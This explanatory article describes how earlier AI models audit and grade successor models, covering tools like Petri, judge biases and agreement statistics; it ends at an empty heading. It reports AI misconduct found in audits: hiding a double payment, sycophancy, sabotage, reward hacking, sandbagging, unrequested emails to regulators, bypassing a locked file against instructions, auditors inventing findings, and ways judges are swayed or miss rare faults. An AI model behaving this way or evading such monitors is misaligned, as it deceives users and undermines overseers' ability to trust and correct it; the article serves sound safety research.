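# Earlier AI models as auditors and graders of their successors

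## What does it mean for one AI model to audit the next?

Before releasing a new language model, a developer has to find out how it behaves. The model may flatter users, lie to them, help with crimes, cheat on its tasks or damage the developer's own work, and it may do these things only in rare situations. Researchers call the search for such problems alignment auditing, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines as investigating AI systems to uncover hidden or unintended behaviours. People used to do most of this work by hand, but they increasingly give large parts of it to existing models, so an earlier model helps to examine its successor.

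The model under review is the *target*. When a developer replaces one model with another, the earlier one is the *predecessor* and the later one is the *successor*. An *auditor* is a model that builds test situations and interacts with the target to see what it does. A *judge* is a model that scores the result against written criteria. A *reviewer* is any model that does either job or both.

### One review from start to finish

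Suppose a company has trained Model B to replace its current product, Model A. (The example is fictional, but its setup follows real audits.) In a short text called a *seed instruction*, a researcher asks Model A, the auditor, to test whether B admits its own costly mistakes. A then invents a scenario. It writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts, telling B that it keeps the books for a small building firm. A also makes up a payments tool for B to use and plays the firm's office manager. Because the firm and its money don't exist, A writes the list that comes back when B asks the tool for the month's invoices.

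Some messages later, the ledger shows that B has paid a supplier twice. The office manager asks whether the month is ready to close, and B replies that every payment reconciles. A asks again, in case B has overlooked the entry, and gets the same answer. A then rewinds the conversation and has the manager say that mistakes are no problem. This time B reports the double payment.

The *transcript* is the full record of the session, including messages, tool calls and any reasoning that B wrote out. A judge, here a second copy of Model A with different instructions, scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of several criteria. It gives an 8 for deception toward the user. The researchers have set their threshold at 7, so the transcript goes into a queue for a person to read.

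The researcher finds a line in B's reasoning where B notices the double entry and decides to leave it out, so the researcher keeps the flag. In the next transcript, the auditor, playing the manager, told B that a false delivery date was correct, and B gave that date to a customer. The judge overlooked what the auditor had told B, so the researcher discards the case.

A real audit works in much the same way on a larger scale. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. The audit used about 700 seed instructions to produce about 2,100 transcripts, and one researcher had two hours to classify the five models. He got all five right, but the automated part would have failed without him, because its summary report and average scores exposed only one saboteur.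 The scores on individual transcripts were nearly always correct for the other two, but averaging hid them among thousands of sessions in which even the harmless models behaved erratically. The researcher found the evidence by opening the transcripts with the highest scores.

### Measuring a reviewer

To measure how good a reviewer is, researchers need *ground truth*, the correct verdict on each case from a source other than the reviewer. They can create it by training or prompting a flaw into a test model, and then check whether the audit finds that flaw. Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with planted behaviours, for this purpose. Alternatively, people can carefully read and label transcripts, as METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, did in 2025 with a set of agent logs. However, careful labelling is slow, and a planted flaw may not resemble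 the flaws that ordinary training produces.

Given ground truth, two numbers describe a judge. The *detection rate* is the share of real cases that it flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Say the review of Model B produces 1,000 transcripts, and careful labelling finds real misconduct in 20 of them. The researchers can set the threshold for a flag high or low:

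| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged, out of 20 | 16 | 19 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 95% |
| Innocent cases flagged, out of 980 | 49 | 196 |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 20% |
| Transcripts for a person to read | 65 | 215 |
| Share of those that are real | 25% | 9% |
| Reading time at 20 minutes each | 22 hours | 72 hours |

Reading all 1,000 would take 333 hours, so either threshold saves a lot of work. But the lower threshold takes 50 more hours to find three more real cases, and even at the high threshold three flags out of four are false, because misconduct is rare. If *p* is the share of transcripts that contain misconduct, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of flags that are real is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With the same judge and threshold, a flag is therefore less likely to be real when the target model misbehaves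 less often. If Model B's own successor misbehaved a tenth as often, in 2 transcripts out of 1,000, about 3% of the judge's flags at the high threshold would be real.

The high-threshold figures are roughly what current models achieve on some kinds of misconduct. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) ran several models over METR's labelled logs. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best model caught nearly all the reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a good score, and around 80% of the sandbagging, where an agent hides what it can do. They consider such reviewers extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but do not think the models they tested are a feasible approach in settings that require catching almost every instance.

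A judge's detection rate also doesn't account for behaviours the auditor failed to provoke. If no scenario gives Model B a chance to hide a mistake, no transcript will contain a hidden mistake, and even a perfect judge will have none to flag. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours. A clean result is therefore much stronger evidence about the kinds of situation the auditor tried than about those it didn't.

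### Why developers turned to models

Auditors now have more material than people can read. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated. According to Hall and Thompson, the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and a message board holding about 1.2 million file fragments. A token is a word or a piece of one, so a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. METR's small team gave most of the analysis to AI agents.

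The list of behaviours to check grows too. A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead its user, but the same model with access to e-mail and a code repository, working unsupervised for days, can also delete files, leak documents or tamper with the software that monitors it. Each of these possibilities needs its own test scenarios. Anthropic said it built Petri, its open-source auditing tool, because the volume and complexity of potential behaviours far exceed what researchers can test by hand.

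Hiring more people would only partly help. Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that it is difficult to find enough qualified auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role.

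One advantage of AI auditors over human ones is that they can repeat a test many times from the same blank state. A person who has found the planted flaw in a test model already knows the answer, so they can't take the test again. Anthropic uses this repeatability to compare methods by giving an auditing agent a new tool, running it repeatedly, and checking whether it succeeds more often.

### Origins

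Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults, and for chatbots it used to depend on people writing the attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) instead had a language model write 500,000 opening questions for a chatbot that ran on the same underlying model. A much smaller model, trained to recognise offensive text, marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. Model-written evaluations, in which a language model drafts a whole set of test questions about a stated trait, followed later that year. Models began to serve as judges in 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that GPT-4, when choosing the better of two chatbot answers, agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another. In 2025 models began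 to do both the testing and the judging. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), teams of human researchers investigated a model with a secret, planted goal. A few months later Anthropic gave AI agents the same task. A single agent solved it 13% of the time, and many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings solved it 42% of the time. By December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) included adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and monitoring.

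### Who should review the new model?

A developer checking a new model can choose from four reviewers: the model's predecessor, the new model itself, a model from another developer, or a smaller model trained for the job. A single audit can use several of them.

A model's predecessor is the obvious choice to audit it. When Anthropic tested how well Claude Mythos Preview followed the company's written principles, for example, it had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, score about 1,000 transcripts. It used a *helpful-only* version, trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. Refusals are a practical problem in this work. Hall and Thompson wanted to test two recent Claude models as reviewers, but both declined to label the logs.

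Asking the target to review itself gives the developer the most capable reviewer it has. But the review is circular, because whatever leads the target to misbehave may also lead it to approve of the misbehaviour. Researchers sometimes use a similar arrangement for convenience. Before their blind audit, Treutlein and colleagues measured how often each of their five models committed sabotage. They used one of the two harmless models as the judge, and they had trained the other four models from that same one.

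A model from another developer has a different training history, so its mistakes should overlap less with the target's. Combining its scores with those of other judges can also dilute the bias of any single judge. In a comparison across companies, Anthropic averaged the scores of three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. However, using an outside judge may require a competitor's system to process the output of an unreleased model.

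A small specialist auditor has less general ability but is trained for one task. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, by rewarding it for good investigations of targets with planted behaviours. It matched the much larger Opus 4.6 overall and scored slightly higher on audit quality, at 72.7 against 68.0. Under their first reward schemes, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. They fixed this by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including targets with no planted behaviour, so that the auditor also learned when to report nothing. Perez and colleagues had encountered a milder form of the problem in 2022. When they rewarded their question-writing model only for provoking offensive replies, it came to rely on one trick, and 78%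 of its questions contained the word "invisible".

### For and against the predecessor

The main advantage of a predecessor as an auditor is that people already know it. It has been in public use for months and has been audited itself, and researchers have had time to learn where it goes wrong. If they know that it becomes lenient toward the end of long transcripts, they can read those endings themselves. The predecessor is also already running when developers want to examine a new model during training, before they have grounds to trust anything the new model reports about itself.

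However, the predecessor is usually the weaker model. Model A can recognise a false statement about a double payment, but it may miss a subtle flaw that Model B has slipped into a large program because it lacks the skill to see it. A's good record doesn't show that it can catch such flaws, since A earned that record on earlier and easier targets.

The earlier model and its target are also often closely related, because the same company built both, probably with similar methods and overlapping data. Treutlein and colleagues note that existing Claude models even generate some of the training data for later ones. A blind spot in the earlier model can thus reappear in its successor, where the earlier model is badly placed to notice it. Treutlein and colleagues also consider a worse case, in which current models deliberately undermine the work and leave the next generation less safe. A reviewer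 can also go wrong without intending to. METR's investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model they used to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

How far a developer can rely on a predecessor therefore depends on cost and on trust. It is unclear whether reviews get cheaper with each generation. Better reviewers may raise fewer false alarms for people to sort through, but newer targets work for longer, leave more text and can do more things that need checking. METR had to ask OpenAI to raise its usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, and Hall and Thompson estimate that analysing that one incident cost roughly $400,000. It is also unclear how far to trust a verdict when the reviewer is weaker than the target, shares its flaws or might cover for it. METR's team acknowledged the last possibility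 when it wrote of its own AI analysts: "We were not robust to the possibility that these agents were deceptive".

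## How does one model grade another's output?

Every finding in a model-run review depends on a judge model reading some text and returning a score. Researchers call this model-graded evaluation, or LLM-as-a-judge. The steps are much the same for a short answer as for the transcript of a long session.

### From an item to a final figure

The *item* is the thing to grade. In the fictional review of Model B, one item is the transcript in which B tells the office manager that every payment reconciles. Models behave differently from run to run, so Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends several attempts at each test. It also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

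The *rubric* defines what each score means. "Rate B's honesty from 1 to 10" is a poor rubric because two readers could disagree about whether leaving out a double payment is as bad as denying it. Under a better one, B would score a 1 if it reports the payment unprompted, a 5 if it leaves the payment out but admits it when asked, and an 8 or more if it has seen the payment and denies it. The better rubric would also exclude false statements that someone had assured B were true, which might have prevented the mistaken flag about the delivery date.

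The judge's prompt combines the rubric, the item and any background with instructions on how to reply. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of judges on agents' tool calls, gave each judge the user's request, a description of the available tools and the agent's calls. The judge returned a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria, such as whether the agent chose the right tools and used them in the right order, and justified each score in a sentence. Small details in the prompt can matter. The standard version told judges to start from full marks. When the researchers changed the starting point to 0.5, scores for the two weakest agents moved 4 to 6 points closer to the correct ones, while scores for the three strongest moved at most 1 point closer.

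A program then reads the score from the reply, which can fail if the judge ignores the required format. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges in seven languages, and the three smallest gave a readable verdict only 63% to 74% of the time. Finally, the program combines the scores. It can require a pass on every criterion, set a threshold for a weighted total, or average over many items. The blind audit by Treutlein and colleagues showed that averages work better for common faults than for rare ones.

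### Scores, choices and reference answers

The judge of Model B grades one transcript at a time and gives it an absolute score. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) points out that this form fits when there is no second answer to compare, or when it matters how bad a fault is. Most audits need it for both reasons. But only the rubric fixes the scale, so a judge with a loose rubric can drift toward harsh or lenient marks without anyone noticing.

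In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. This works well for ranking models, and it can reveal differences too small to show on a ten-point scale. But it doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable, because a judge could still name a winner if Models A and B both hid the double payment.

If the correct answer is known, the judge can be given it as a reference. This suits questions with only one right answer, such as a firm's balance at the end of the month, but is less reliable for tasks that an agent can do in several ways. Verma and colleagues had a program compute the correct scores, then tested judges with and without a reference. On hard requests handled by a small agent, the reference raised one judge's agreement with the correct scores from 77% to 84%. Across the benchmark, however, it lowered Gemini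 2.5 Pro's agreement by 3.9 points and GPT-5.4's by 1.5, because these judges marked down agents that had done the job in a different order. When Gemini was given references from unrelated tasks, it did exactly as well on medium and hard requests as with the right ones, which suggests that it was reacting more to the presence of a reference than to its contents.

### Checking a judge against people

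To validate a judge, researchers have people label a sample of items without seeing the judge's scores, then run the judge on the same items and compare the results. *Raw agreement* is the share of items on which the judge and the people give the same verdict. In 13 studies of medical judges that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews, raw agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. The human labels can also help researchers statistically correct the judge's overall rates.

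Such figures depend on whose labels count as correct. One of the medical judges agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. They also depend on how common each verdict is. Take the earlier review of Model B, with the threshold for a flag set high:

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found misconduct | 16 | 4 | 20 |
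| People found none | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The judge and the people agree on 16 + 931 = 947 transcripts, or 94.7%. However, a judge that cleared every transcript without reading it would agree with them on 980. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Here the people flag 2% of the transcripts and the judge flags 6.5%. If both had placed their flags at random, they would agree on flagging 0.02 × 0.065 of the transcripts and on clearing 0.98 × 0.935, so *p*ₑ is 0.9176. Kappa is (0.947 − 0.9176) / (1 − 0.9176), or about 0.36. The judge that cleared everything would have a kappa of 0.

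This judge's kappa is only 0.36, even though it catches 80% of the misconduct and wrongly flags only 5% of the innocent cases. With the same two rates on a sample where half the transcripts contained misconduct, raw agreement would fall to 87.5% and kappa would rise to 0.75. This makes kappa hard to interpret when misconduct is rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human labels on one kind of violation and about zero on two others. The near-zero values arose largely because those violations were rare, so a few disagreements were enough to bring kappa close to zero despite high raw agreement.

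*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) therefore argues against using kappa to choose judges when the correct labels are known. Its alternative is the average of the share of real cases that the judge flags and the share of innocent cases that it clears. The judge of Model B scores 87.5% on either sample, and the judge that clears everything scores 50%. For an audit, reporting the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately is even more useful, since missing a saboteur and wasting a researcher's time are not equally harmful.

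A judge may be reliable on one criterion and not on another. In a 2026 study of chatbots' replies to users showing signs of psychosis, three judges agreed with a human consensus at kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56. On individual criteria, such as whether the reply validated a delusion, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

### MT-Bench and its successors

Later checks of this kind follow the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, and its collection of chatbot answers with human preferences, MT-Bench, is still widely used. The study also described three biases that researchers still test for. A judge model may favor an answer because of its position, because it is longer, or because the judge wrote it.

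MT-Bench no longer separates good judges from mediocre ones. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on it in *Reliability without Validity*, and each agreed with people on 79% to 85% of the comparisons that people had not called a tie. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 83.2% and GPT-5.4, from 2026, scored 83.6%. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the same two models scored 67% and 81%. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A judge that predicts which chatbot answers people prefer may therefore be poor at spotting errors, and spotting errors matters more in an audit.

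Norman and colleagues also report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance, but with their own estimate of chance agreement, one third, 85% would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which their agreement figure excludes.

Verma and colleagues' benchmark is closer to an audit because its judges grade what agents did. The judges did worse as requests became vaguer. On hard requests without a reference answer, the best and worst of the six main judges were within about 4 points of each other for every agent, although the judges ranged from a 20-billion-parameter open model to the largest commercial models.

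### Order of presentation

A model comparing two answers may favour one because of its position, though newer models do this much less. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the answers and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the same prompt again. The swap changed an extra 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two judges from 2024, and at most an extra 6 for five models from 2026.

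The error persists in some models and tasks, though. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to choose between two summaries, with no ties allowed, and swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of their choices. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs of summaries, and in 87% of those it chose whichever summary came second.

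Irrelevant changes to the prompt are most likely to overturn a verdict when it is a close call. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, judges that are cheap to run and return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Across most of their tests, such changes overturned 30% of the verdicts the models gave with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%.

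The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and to record a tie if the verdicts differ. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured the effect of swapping on five judges from 2024 and 2025. On MT-Bench, agreement with people rose by 1 to 5 points. On LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive, agreement fell for all five judges, by up to 11 points, because a tie is always wrong there. Swapping doubles the number of calls to the judge. Absolute scoring avoids position bias because the judge sees only one answer.

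### Length, tone and formatting

Judges used to reward long answers, and some still do. Ten of the twelve judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested chose the longer answer more often than people did. The average difference was small (65% against 60%), but for overall quality it grew to 9 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Most of those judges date from 2024 and 2025. The 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested had the opposite bias. When the researchers padded the better answer, all five became more likely to reject it, even with instructions to ignore length. None of the remedies that Soumik tried reduced length bias in every judge, so developers have to test their own judge by padding the better answer as well as the worse one.

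Emotional tone has a stronger effect. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When they did this to the better of two answers, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. Tone also biased the 2026 language models. Some of the fall may be justified, because an emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear. Judges also tended to reject answers that contained invented citations, even when those answers were better.

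Formatting can affect a judge's preference even when the content is identical. Soumik gave judges the same material as plain prose and with headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges preferred the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average. Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason first reduced their bias by a fifth to a third.

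### Text that sways the judge

The item may also contain text that affects the judge's verdict but isn't evidence, such as an agent's assurance that it has checked everything. Judges differ in how much such claims affect them. Lukassen and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt claiming that most people preferred the worse answer. This changed 6% of verdicts for the language model Qwen3.8-27B, but 26% and 27% for two typed decision models built on it. Adapting a model into a judge that is cheaper to run can therefore bring back a weakness that the model had largely lost.

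One remedy is to grade what an agent did and disregard what it claims. In *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a model extracted small facts from an agent's actions and their results, such as the dates of a flight's arrival and a hotel booking. A logic program then checked whether those facts broke any of the user's rules. This was on average 16.6% more accurate than asking a judge for an overall verdict. However, the verdicts treated as correct came from a vote of three AI models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which was also the judge in the main comparison, so the result shows closer agreement with other models, not necessarily with people.

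### Vague rubrics and unstable verdicts

Anthropic says vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgments, and it considers a task well written if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Dev and colleagues compared five ways of setting up absolute scoring on tasks ranging from essay marking to recognising harmful answers. Putting one detailed rubric in a single prompt worked best, reducing the average distance from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale compared with their baseline graders.

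Splitting the rubric further is less reliable. Dev and colleagues found that grading each criterion separately did consistently worse than the single rubric. Mikhailov and colleagues found almost no difference when judges gave only verdicts, but accuracy fell by 3 points on the study's measure when judges also gave explanations. By contrast, Verma and colleagues gained 5 to 6.5 points by asking for a score on each criterion in the same reply instead of using a free-form prompt. With a different judge and agent, the gain shrank to 4 points on easy requests and disappeared on hard ones.

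Even with a clear rubric, a judge may score the same item differently when run again. Much of this variation comes from *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0, but as few as 70% at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature makes verdicts more repeatable but not more accurate. In Verma and colleagues' tests, changing it altered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. A judge can also be consistently wrong. Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable judges Norman and colleagues tested, and also the most biased by order, favouring one position about 69% of the time.

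### Several judges, and reasoning before the score

Taking a majority vote of several judges improves accuracy little or not at all, because their mistakes often overlap instead of cancelling out. Verma and colleagues' panel of six only matched its best member. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study, a vote of the five best judges was slightly less accurate than the best judge alone, and a panel of all twelve did worse. When one of the five best judges was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time. Even a unanimous verdict is weak evidence that it is right, because on 9% of comparisons all five agreed on a verdict that people rejected, usually by naming a winner where people saw a tie.

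Asking the judge to reason before scoring is cheaper, and its effect varies widely. Verma and colleagues switched one judge's reasoning on and off and found a difference of at most 0.3 points. Soumik found a large gain for one judge out of five. The table shows agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, including ties, and how many percentage points each remedy added:

| Judge | No remedy | Swapped order | Finer rubric | Reasoning first | All three |
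|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | +0.8 | +2.0 | +7.2 | +11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | +4.7 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | +3.0 | +2.2 | +1.0 | +4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | +1.5 | −1.0 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.5 |

With 400 comparisons, differences below about 4 points could be noise. The combination helped the weakest judge most and did not measurably help GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. On LLMBar, the combination lowered three judges' agreement by 7 to 13 points, largely because of the forced ties. Reasoning first did not lower any judge's agreement there, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 13 points.

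A judge's written reasoning also helps in an audit by pointing the researcher to the passage behind a flag. But a convincing explanation is not evidence that the verdict is correct. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people the judges' explanations without the answers they referred to. When the judge was wrong, its explanation clearly supported the wrong verdict in 87% of cases and pointed to the right one in only 2%. Researchers will therefore seldom catch a judge's mistakes from its explanations alone, and have to read the transcript.

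## How does an auditing agent investigate a new model?

A judge can score only the behavior that the auditor draws out of the target model. To draw out a rare fault, the auditor has to build a believable situation, respond to what the target does, and try again when an approach fails. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, is a useful example because its code and documentation are public. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

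### Petri's loop

*Petri Concepts*, a guide from Meridian Labs, the non-profit that now maintains Petri, describes three models, each with its own view of the session. Only the auditor receives the seed instruction. It sets up the scenario, plays the user and invents the tool results, as in the earlier test with the payments tool. It can also change the tools partway through. The session ends when the auditor stops it or reaches the turn limit, which is 30 by default according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

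The auditor can rewind the conversation, which removes the discarded branch from the target's history but not from the auditor's. It can also write the opening words of the target's reply to see how the target continues, a technique called prefilling. Petri now disables prefilling by default because many recent models no longer allow it.

Suppose Model A is auditing Model B again, this time for flattery. (The scenario is fictional, but every step uses a real feature of Petri.) The seed instruction tells A to play someone who has spent a year planning a bakery, hopes for praise, and has made a budgeting mistake that ruins the plan. If B points out the mistake, A should rewind and try another approach.

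The auditing agent starts by writing a system prompt that makes the new model the assistant on a website for small businesses. It also declares a tool for opening uploaded files, but no program runs when the tool is called. It then writes as a customer called Nora, who says she is resigning from her job on Friday, has uploaded her budget and would like help announcing her bakery to her friends.

B calls the tool, and A writes the budget that comes back. It lists sales of 400 loaves a week at $6 each, which would bring in about $10,400 a month, but it lists monthly income as $24,000. Costs are $15,000. B replies that the income looks far too high and that Nora should check it before she resigns.

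That is a good answer, so A rewinds to the start. In the new branch, Nora adds that her father is an accountant and has reviewed the figures. B opens the same budget, writes a cheerful announcement and doesn't mention the income. When A has Nora ask whether the numbers look healthy, B answers that a profit of $9,000 a month is an excellent start, and A ends the session.

The judge receives both branches as a single transcript with numbered messages and a mark where they split. It gives B a 7 for unprompted sycophancy and cites the message about the excellent start. It also gives a 4 for concerning behaviour and a 1 for evaluation awareness, because B never suggested that Nora might be part of a test.

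Together, the two branches show that B can find the mistake, but that a sentence about an accountant is enough to stop B from mentioning it. However, rewinding can also change what the auditor is testing. In Meridian Labs' own example, the auditor plays a user near the start of a manic episode who wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada that night. If the target urges caution, the auditor can rewind and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip, leaving out the savings. Helping with that trip is much easier to defend, so someone has to check whether the new branch still tests for the same fault.

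### Scores and readers

Petri comes with 38 scoring dimensions, and researchers can add their own. Most describe faults in the target, but a few describe faults in the audit, such as an auditor that failed to carry out the scenario, a conversation stuck in a loop or an implausible setup. Meridian Labs advises checking the scores for audit faults before trusting the rest. For example, if A had forgotten to put the mistake in Nora's budget, B's praise would have been accurate.

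By default, the judge scores every dimension in one reply. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 65 transcripts that Petri had flagged for evaluation awareness. A judge that scored one dimension per call agreed more closely with the human labels. Dev and colleagues had found that splitting a rubric made grading worse, but they divided a single mark into parts, whereas Petri's dimensions are largely separate questions.

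A judge may also refuse to score a transcript with disturbing content. Meridian Labs changed Petri in version 3.0.6 to keep such transcripts and leave the score empty. A researcher who sorts transcripts by score could easily overlook them, although they may include some of the worst behaviour.

The scores mainly help people decide which transcripts to read. They don't measure how often a fault would occur in ordinary use, because they depend on which seeds the researchers chose. They are more useful for comparing a predecessor and its successor on the same seeds, with the same auditor and judge. Even then, a problem may show up in a dimension other than the obvious one. In the blind audit by Treutlein and colleagues, the researcher found many of the incriminating transcripts by looking at high scores for unprompted bizarre behaviour, although Petri also had a dimension for sabotage of Anthropic.

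Reading transcripts can also suggest the next experiment. When Anthropic first ran Petri on a range of models, several targets discovered wrongdoing at their fictional employers and tried to report it to outsiders. The researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Targets reported wrongdoing less often when the system prompt gave them less freedom to act, and when the company's leaders weren't involved. But some also tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that these models may have been following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

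### From version 1 to version 3

The first release came with 111 seed instructions, covering behaviours such as deception, flattery, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown. Anthropic tried them on 14 models and called the results "both very provisional and extremely valuable". It warned that so few scenarios would miss many unusual cases, and that using current models as auditors limited what the tests could find.

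A more pressing problem was that targets often recognised the test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, added a model that checks each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. This checker has to distinguish oddities that the scenario requires, such as unusual access to secrets in a test of whether the target leaks them, from avoidable mistakes, such as a file whose contents change each time the target opens it.

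Anthropic also rewrote the seeds. It added names and places so that the auditor had less to invent, removed explicit mentions of a lack of oversight, and moved opportunities for misconduct to later in the conversation. The changes made recent Claude models voice suspicion less often, but they also made some targets miss the opportunity for misconduct. A low score can therefore mean either that the target chose not to misbehave or that it didn't notice the opportunity.

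Version 2.0 added 70 seeds, including some in which several models could collude and others in which the target could call on a model without safety training. Anthropic finds it useful to try draft seeds on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. If an older model misbehaves, that shows the seed can provoke the behaviour, which makes a newer model's refusal more informative.

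Version 3.0 of Petri separated the auditor's code from the target's, so that researchers can replace either one. Anthropic also handed the project to Meridian Labs, so that people in and outside the industry would see its results as neutral. Meridian Labs now develops it with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The realism check from version 2.0 is still available but is off by default.

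### What invented scenarios miss

An auditor that invents everything in a test scenario can exaggerate one fault and hide another. Ahlqvist and colleagues had Petri's auditor draft four versions of each move. A copy of the target model criticised the drafts, helped refine them, and then picked the one that looked most like real use. The resulting audits were subtler and more gradual, and revealed different misconduct.

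In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as e-mailing a regulator. It did so when the scenario combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody else to contact. The more realistic audits never combined all three, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the company instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, behaved worse in the more realistic audits. It refused when the auditor announced a harmful aim, but it often went along when the harm was part of routine work, even after noting the problem in its reasoning.

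Making an audit more realistic also takes computing power that could be used to run it for longer. When Ahlqvist and colleagues instead used a similar amount of computing power to run the auditor for 235 turns over many branches, the worst branch contained more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits but was less believable. They recommend more branches for finding as much misconduct as possible in current models, and more realism if the worry is that a model behaves well because it has noticed the test.

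For coding agents, real software can replace part of the invented world. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that runs the target inside the program its users would have, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI. The program supplies the system prompt and tools, so the auditor can no longer create them. The auditor still makes up what most tools return. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that the auditor can also rewrite details the program inserts, such as the name of the working folder, that might otherwise contradict the story. The files are still imaginary, so a careless auditor can reveal to the target that it is being tested.

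In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) instead started from 100 public records of people using a coding agent for real work. For each record and seed, a model chose a natural place to cut the record off, and the auditor continued from there as the user for up to three exchanges. The judge read everything but scored only what happened after the cut. In one seed, the user asked only "how" and "why" questions, so any change to the code went beyond the request. In another, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be locked.

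Kimi K3 kept bypassing the lock even after the project's written instructions prohibited it, while GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped. This kind of audit is suited to finding misconduct that can happen at any moment in ordinary work. It is less suited to rare situations that no recorded session resembles, and three exchanges give slow-building problems little time to appear.

### Anthropic's three agents

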